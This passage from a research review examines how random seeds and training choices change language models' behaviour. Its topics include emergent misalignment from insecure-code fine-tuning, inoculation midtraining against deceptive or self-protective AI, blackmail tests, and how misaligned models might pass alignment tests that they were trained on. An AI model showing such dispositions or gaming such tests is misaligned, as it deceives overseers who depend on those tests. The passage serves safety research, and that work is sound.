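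The size of the effect is the secure version's average score minus the insecure version's. GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two of the 12 open models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds. The table lists those two and the three models that showed a significant effect with a single seed. Schreiber and Goldstein found no emergent misalignment in the other seven, though they had results from only one seed for one of these models.

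| Model | Weights (billions) | Effect with first seed | Effect with second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 |

Counting significant results makes the seeds look less consistent than they were. Llama-3.1-70B only just missed the usual threshold of p = 0.05 with its first seed. DeepSeek-V3.1 counts as consistent because both of its effects were significant, yet they differed by 1.36 points, the largest gap between seeds for any model. Across the 11 models with results for both seeds, the correlation between the two seeds' effects is 0.92, or 0.83 without the two most extreme models. The same models were therefore largely susceptible with both seeds, but how strongly they were affected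 varied more.

Two seeds per model are too few to support many other conclusions. Both runs of each model also started from the same pre-trained weights, so these results don't show whether a second DeepSeek-V3.1, pre-trained from scratch on the same text, would be equally susceptible.

Larger models tended to show a stronger effect (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o). Schreiber and Goldstein caution that a few very large models may account for this, and that size is hard to separate from model family. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the effect was about twice as large in one version of DeepSeek-V3.1 as in the other, even though both have the same number of weights.

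The training examples mattered even more. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became significantly misaligned on the same sentences. Many of those sentences are about harm and safety, which are much closer to dangerous medical advice than to insecure code. On a separate test of truthfulness, which is further from the training examples, only seven of the 12 showed significant damage. As with image classifiers, the outcome seems to be least predictable where the training data provide the least information about it.

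The seed also affected when the misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every five steps during about 40 steps of fine-tuning on code and looked for the last version without a significant effect. In the seven runs that ended up misaligned, that version had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill on average. For Qwen3-235B, it came at step 24 with one seed, when the model had 97% of the skill, and at step 12 with the other, when it had 75%. Stopping early would therefore have avoided most of the measured misalignment at little cost, but the right moment to stop differed between runs. (The lack of a significant effect also doesn't prove that a version was unharmed.)

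In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how fast a model learned at different points in one fine-tuning job, to try to push it towards a different solution. They found no run that fitted the training examples equally well and behaved clearly better on other questions. This suggests that the fine-tuning led to much the same result even when the learning speed varied, although they tested only one job.

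They could also predict how badly a model would do on particular questions from its internal activity before fine-tuning. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a similar pattern. They measured how close each test question was to the average training example inside the original model. The closer the question was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour across 12 combinations of model and training data.

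If the original model determines so much of the outcome, a new pre-training seed might change emergent misalignment more than a new fine-tuning seed does, as it did with jailbreaks. That would explain why the two seeds in each of Schreiber and Goldstein's pairs mostly agreed. But nobody in these studies varied the pre-training seed, so this is only a guess.

### Repeating reinforcement learning

Results for reinforcement learning differ sharply depending on what researchers measure. The clearest case of a property that changed with the seed comes from *Why2Speak*, which reported effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for three runs with the same reward.

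In that experiment, a model with 8 billion weights reads a group conversation, reasons in writing and then decides whether to speak or stay silent. To test whether the decision depended on the written reasoning, the researchers counted how many decisions changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway, and how many changed when they replaced it with neutral text of the same length. Before reinforcement learning, cutting it off changed 27.7% of the decisions and replacing it changed 40.3%. The difference, +0.126, suggests that the content of the first half helped preserve the decision. A negative value means that keeping half of the real reasoning changed more decisions than the neutral text did.

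Three runs were rewarded only for correct decisions, and their values averaged about +0.029. Three others got a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning, and their values were +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063, an average of about +0.084. The difference between the averages is about as large as its standard error, so six runs are not enough to show that the bonus had any effect.

A researcher with only one run could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. All three results without the bonus, including the negative one (p = 0.0015), were statistically significant when the researchers treated each decision as a separate piece of evidence. Such a test shows that a particular model has the property, but not that the reward produced it. *Why2Speak* therefore recommends comparing rewards across several runs.

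The training method may have made chance unusually important. It compares eight attempts at each conversation, and the model learns from a conversation only if the attempts earn different rewards. In about 15 of every 16 conversations, all eight attempts earned the same reward, so each update relied on very few examples. Different examples might have changed the model in a different way, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

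Success at the task itself has been much more stable in larger models. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes training models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights to write programs, with three rules for which test cases to include and three seeds per rule. The standard deviation between seeds in the share of problems solved was less than 0.5 percentage points for the larger model and about 0.7 to 1 point for the smaller one. In *MLToolBench*, three runs of an agent with 35 billion weights solved between 46.8% and 48.8% of familiar tasks, and every run of a better training method beat all three.

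*Correctness vs Efficiency* also measures something closer to a disposition, which is how often a model writes programs that are correct in principle but use too much time or memory. When training included only the smallest test cases, 17.3% of the larger model's programs failed in this way, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points between seeds. The choice of test cases changed this rate in the same direction in every run, and by much more than the seed did.

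A plausible explanation for the contrast with *Why2Speak* is that the reward determines how many problems a model solves but does little to determine how it uses its reasoning. That would fit the theory of underspecification. But the experiments also differ in model size and method, and three seeds give only a rough idea of the spread. Jose and Stastny's results fall in between. Runs with the same training differed noticeably in how badly they behaved outside the programming tasks, but every run with the extra documents behaved worse than every run without them.

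### Reports from inside a frontier developer

Evidence about the most capable models comes mostly from remarks by people who train them. According to The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, an OpenAI developer who posts under the name Roon wrote that a model's personality can change with every training run, even with the same data. Roon attributed this to random elements of training such as reinforcement learning.

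In 2023, another OpenAI employee, James Betker, seemed to claim the opposite. He wrote that with enough weights and training time, nearly every model trained on the same dataset "converges to the same point" (quoted in Willison, 2024). On this view, the data determine a model's behaviour, and the network design and settings affect only efficiency.

Neither gave measurements, and they may have meant different things. Two models could be equally good at producing text that resembles their data and still seem to users to have different characters, especially after reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues' results count against the strongest reading of Betker's claim, since models trained on the same text failed on noticeably different prompts. But Betker's claim was about models with enough weights and training time, and a model with a billion weights may not have enough of either.

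OpenAI has also published experiments on training for good behaviour, which could have shown how much that behaviour varies between runs. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. After pre-training, one version was trained on 230,000 invented documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about systems that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

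On questions that resembled the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. In conversations and practical tasks, the differences mostly disappeared, and some reversed. The version trained on documents about badly behaved systems did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved systems on a test of concern for human well-being, but worse on a test of blackmail. The researchers say they have no good explanation for why the documents about bad behaviour sometimes led to better behaviour. They suggest that training on descriptions of misbehaviour may make it easier for a model to learn to avoid it.

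Chance is another possible explanation for the odd results, and the experiment can't rule it out because OpenAI trained only one model for each condition. Two models trained on the same documents might have differed by as much. Where the experiment found no difference, a lucky run in one condition could have hidden a real but modest effect.

A second OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, provides stronger evidence. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. Their model beat one trained only on the usual data on 44 of 53 tests of safety and good behaviour, and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. They too report only one model for each condition, and their error bars cover the sampling of test answers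 but not differences between training runs.

A majority this large would occur less than once in 100,000 tries if the models were equally good and the tests were independent, but the tests aren't independent. Jagadeesh and colleagues argue that many of them partly measure the same underlying traits, and they found that one common factor accounted for 28% of the variation in scores among 13 OpenAI models. A single lucky training run could therefore raise a model's score on many tests at once.

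Their other conditions make luck a less likely explanation, though they were not designed as repeats. Another model, trained only on conversations about health, improved on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of cheating in programming. A third, trained on conversations that excluded health and science, improved on tests of health advice. So three runs with the same kind of reward did better than the ordinary model. A fourth run also makes it less likely that all three looked good only because the ordinary model was unlucky. It used the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness, and did not differ significantly from the ordinary model on any of the ten tests reported.

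These runs support the claim that the reward improved behaviour on average. They don't show how much the result would vary if OpenAI repeated any one of them, which matters for predicting whether the next model will have the same traits. Kirouane and Petrocheilos say that in their work on Greek, they compared training recipes on the assumption that repeating one would give the same score, until they repeated one and the score changed.

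### Why nobody repeats the largest runs

The computation needed for pre-training grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text. A developer could therefore use the computation for ten identical runs to train one model with about three times as many weights on about three times as much text. The larger model would probably be a better product, and nine of the ten identical models would be largely redundant.

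Academic researchers face the same choice with smaller budgets, so PolyPythias contains only small models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten models with 7 billion weights each that Madaan and colleagues trained from different starting weights in 2024, but those models are not publicly available.

Later stages of training take less compute, so researchers can repeat them on larger models. The table lists each stage and the largest model on which the experiments described so far repeated it.

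| Stage | Weights in the largest model | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 billion | 10 |
| Fine-tuning | 671 billion | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 70 billion | 4 or 5 |

Developers may have made comparisons that they haven't published. Outsiders have to estimate how much frontier models would vary by extrapolating from smaller models or from single stages of training, and either method can give a wrong estimate.

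Some kinds of variation shrink as models grow. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the larger model's scores varied less between seeds. The larger models in PolyPythias became similar again faster after drifting apart, and copies of Qwen2.5 split into two groups at half a billion weights but not at 1.5 billion. But the effect of a new pre-training seed on jailbreaks shows no clear trend with size. A new seed lowered the correlation between profiles by 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. The last figure is slightly lower, but three sizes are a poor basis for predictions about models hundreds of times larger.

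Emergent misalignment shows how extrapolation could fail in the other direction. None of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested with fewer than 30 billion weights became misaligned after training on insecure code, so someone who studied only those models would have seen the same reassuring result from different seeds. The effect appeared only in larger models, and the largest difference between seeds was in a model with 671 billion weights. If small models don't have a disposition, testing them can't show how much it will vary between larger models that do.

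Almost all experiments on larger models start from a single pre-trained network, so they leave out variation between pre-training runs. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that this could hide most of the effect of chance on some dispositions. Two fine-tuned copies of a very large model might behave alike even if a second pre-training run would have produced a model that behaves differently. But current chatbots go through much more training after pre-training than Chang and colleagues' models did. Those models' safety training ended before any reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether a long final stage would make separately pre-trained models more alike or less.

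## Whether variation can be reduced or bad runs screened out

A developer whose training runs turn out differently can change the procedure so that the runs agree, or train several models and keep a good one. Changing the procedure may work, because the amount of variation between runs doesn't seem to be a fixed property of neural networks. For example, Li and colleagues' one-layer bracket networks all learned to count when trained with weight decay. But the runs also need to agree on what the designer intended. If the designer wanted these networks to check nesting, they would all have learned the wrong rule.

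### Sentences that change the rule

In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024, published in 2025 as *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs*), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis changed the training data to see what makes runs agree. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions. As in the question task described earlier, the training questions fit both the English rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, and a rule that moves the first auxiliary. On sentences where the two rules differ, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that follows the English rule scores 100% and one that moves the first auxiliary scores 0%.

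The models also had a second task, repeating a statement word for word. Copying a sentence doesn't show how to turn it into a question, so these statements could include clauses inside the subject, like "who doesn't sing", without giving away the answer. Qin and colleagues varied the copied statements, kept the questions the same and trained 50 seeds on each version. Every model got the familiar questions right, but their results on unfamiliar ones depended heavily on the copied statements.

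| Copied statements with a clause inside the subject | Result on sentences where the rules differ |
|---|---|
| All | Most runs learn the English rule |
| 99% | Runs are much less likely to learn it |
| 90% | Some runs settle on each rule and others on neither |
| 1% | Runs consistently move the first verb |
| None | Runs follow neither rule and score about 25%, as if guessing |

A clause inside the subject separates a noun from its verb, so a model has to track the sentence's structure to predict the verb. If clauses come only at the end, nearby words are usually enough. Qin and colleagues think this is why copying sentences with a clause inside the subject teaches a model something it then uses to form questions.

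The variety of the copied statements also affected whether the runs agreed on a rule. Qin and colleagues counted distinct sentence structures, so "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" count as one structure. When all the copied statements had a clause inside the subject but came in fewer than five structures, the models handled those structures correctly but did not extend the rule to very different ones. With between 5 and 20 structures the runs were erratic, and with at least 50 they reliably learned the English rule. But when 99% of the statements had no such clause, more variety in the remaining 1% made the runs settle on moving the first verb instead.

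Some of the differences between seeds came from when training stopped. In the erratic runs, accuracy on the unfamiliar questions swung up and down throughout training, while accuracy on familiar ones stayed perfect. Two runs that both swing between 20% and 80% could finish 60 points apart just because one stopped at a high point and the other at a low point. The runs that settled all finished at either 100% or 0%.

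These models had a vocabulary of only 72 words, and nobody knows which sentences would play the same role for honesty in a chatbot. Still, the experiment shows that developers can sometimes reduce spread by adding information the original data lacked, even if it comes from a different task.

### When more spread is a good sign

With the original training data, all of Qin and colleagues' runs went through a stage at which they scored 0% on the unfamiliar questions. The runs showed no spread at that stage, although every one was following the wrong rule. The spread appeared later, because some runs improved and others didn't.

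Suppose each run either learns the intended rule and scores 100%, or doesn't and scores 0%. If a share p of runs succeed, the standard deviation between runs is:

100 × √(p(1 − p)) points

As a training procedure improves from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, the spread across its runs first rises and then falls. It is about 10 points when 1% of runs succeed, 50 points when half do, and 10 points again when 99% do.

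Zhao and colleagues saw this pattern when they changed the share of multiple-choice questions in the training data for Qwen2.5. With 10% questions, the copies split into the two groups described earlier. With 5%, most of the 80 copies scored near zero, and above 20% all of them scored about as well as guessing or better. A developer who judged these mixtures by spread alone might have chosen the 5% mixture over the 10% one, even though the 5% mixture did worse.

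### Making reinforcement learning runs agree

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to make a large model's behaviour more predictable by preparing it for later training. They trained an open model with 120 billion weights on invented documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, named by a new token that had no prior meaning for the model. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for dangerous advice about health, money and extreme sports, while telling it that it was in that mode. If the method works, the model should give sensible advice when nobody mentions the mode.

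O'Brien and colleagues compared four sets of documents. One covered risky advice, another covered AI systems that deceive people or protect themselves, a third covered AI systems that help malicious users, and the last was an equal mix of all three. With the mix, the model behaved well outside the special mode in every reinforcement learning run. With each of the other sets, the bad behaviour spread beyond the mode in at least one run. It also spread in at least one run of a simpler method, which skips the documents and tells the model during training that it is a harmful assistant. The researchers suggest that the mix may have worked because it was more varied, which would fit what Qin and colleagues found with sentences.

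This consistency may not hold in further runs. The mix seems to have had only three runs, and three clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. All three also started from the same model, which had already been trained on the documents. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated that earlier training with a new sample of documents of the same size, the protection was far weaker. They conclude that chance in the earlier training affects whether the method works, although the change of documents could also have contributed.

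The three runs also reacted differently to a prompt saying that the model was *not* in the special mode. One misbehaved on both risky-advice questions and general ones. Another still gave risky advice but misbehaved less on general questions, and the third misbehaved less on both. All three had looked safe when the prompt didn't mention the mode, so a test with ordinary prompts would have missed this difference.

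Timing also complicates these comparisons. Training lasted 2,000 steps, and runs of the same model could start to misbehave several hundred steps apart, so a run that looks safe at the end may only be slower to misbehave. On average, the method was no better than the simpler one, and it didn't transfer reliably to a smaller and a larger model.

### Changing how a model learns

Researchers can also look for better outcomes by keeping the data fixed and changing how the size of the updates varies during training. Zhang and colleagues did this while fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice. In some runs, the updates shrank smoothly, and in others their size rose and fell in cycles. The researchers then looked for pairs in which one run fitted the training data better than the other and was also less harmful. The table shows the largest advantage in harmlessness they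 found, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Number of test questions | Largest gap on everyday questions | Largest gap on a harmfulness benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 4.1 | not tested |
| 320 | not tested | 2.1 |

There is little sign that the gap between these schedules on the 24 questions was real, though a developer who saw only those results might think one schedule had produced a much safer model. Sampling error should shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so it should be 3.7 times smaller on the 320-question benchmark, and the gap there was seven times smaller. The average benchmark score was only about 22, so even the best run was quite harmful. The experiment varied the schedule and not the seed, but if new seeds made as little difference, training more copies would not have helped.

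### Choosing among finished runs

Suppose each run has a probability p of producing an acceptable model. The chance that k independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of at least one acceptable model = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run has a 30% chance of producing an acceptable model, five runs give an 83% chance of at least one. That chance falls quickly as acceptable models become rarer.

| Chance that one run is acceptable | 5 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs |
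|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

Selecting good runs therefore works only if the systematic error is small enough, relative to the spread, that some runs come out well. For example, a procedure's runs might score 70 on average when an acceptable model needs at least 90. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, about one run in 44 is acceptable, and 100 runs would probably include at least one. If the standard deviation is 3 points, fewer than one run in a billion is acceptable. Spread can thus help a developer who can train many models and recognise the good ones, although it is bad for a developer who can train only one.

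Picking the best of McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERT models would have helped considerably with swapped subjects and objects, though not enough. It would hardly have helped with passive sentences.

The formula also assumes that the developer knows p. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a procedure works in 60% of runs and a 50% chance that it never works. A single run has a 30% chance of success, but five runs give only a 49% chance of an acceptable model, and no number of runs can raise that above 50%. A comment on the post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* raises a similar objection to treating different alignment methods as independent attempts, because many of them may work or almost none may.

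### A test that can tell good runs from bad

Having an acceptable model among the candidates helps only if the developer can identify it. The same post gives an example in which 10% of models are aligned, meaning they have the goals their developers intended. In the example, 90% of the aligned models pass a test, as do 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, but so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If only 1% of models were aligned, and aligned models were twice as likely to pass as the rest, the chance would be about 2%.

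Suppose again that 30% of runs are acceptable, and that a developer using the same kind of test trains up to five models and keeps the first that passes. The chance of ending up with an acceptable model is then 69%, down from the earlier 83%. There is an 18% chance of keeping a bad model and a 13% chance that none passes. Training more models makes it more likely that one passes, but a model that passes still has only a 79% chance of being acceptable. Raising that chance requires a better test, or a second one that makes different mistakes.

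The post argues that training the model to pass the test would ruin the test if a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass while remaining misaligned. It compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks strangers, without warning, to translate a sentence, and most of those who can do it really speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so anyone can look up the answer.

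But training on a test can be the right choice when passing it requires the intended behaviour, as it did when researchers moved the coin in some of CoinRun's training levels. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures of alignment are better used in training and others kept for testing. A developer who uses every available measure in training has no independent way to check the result.

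### Picking the best score

Selecting the best of many training runs can produce impressive-looking results. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), an early study of language models, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 2,100 times on four standard tasks, changing only the seed. On a task that asks whether one sentence entails another, the best of 625 runs scored 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier reports using the same model and setup. On a task about recognising paraphrases, the best run beat three newer models.

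However, the researchers measured these scores on the same examples they used to pick the best run, and the entailment task had only 277 examples. For a test that small and an error rate of about 25%, Jordan's formula implies that equally good runs would have a standard deviation of around 2 points, so the luckiest of 625 runs would beat the average by 6 or 7 points. Copies fine-tuned from one network tend to disagree less than the formula assumes, so luck probably contributed less than that, but measuring how much of the gain was real would require new examples.

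Some of the variation was certainly real, because on three of the tasks a number of runs failed, doing little better than always giving the most common answer. Dodge and colleagues could often spot these runs early. On the paraphrase task, with enough computing power for 20 complete runs, they got their best results by starting 41 runs and continuing only the 11 most promising after 30% of the training.

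They selected for ordinary accuracy, though, which can be a poor guide to behaviour in new situations. The speech recogniser that did best on familiar recordings did worst on unfamiliar ones. Early stress tests may not help either, since all of Qin and colleagues' runs failed on the unfamiliar questions at first, including those that later learned the English rule. Signs inside a network might distinguish such runs sooner, as attention heads partly did for the bracket networks, but a developer would first have to train enough models to learn which signs are reliable.
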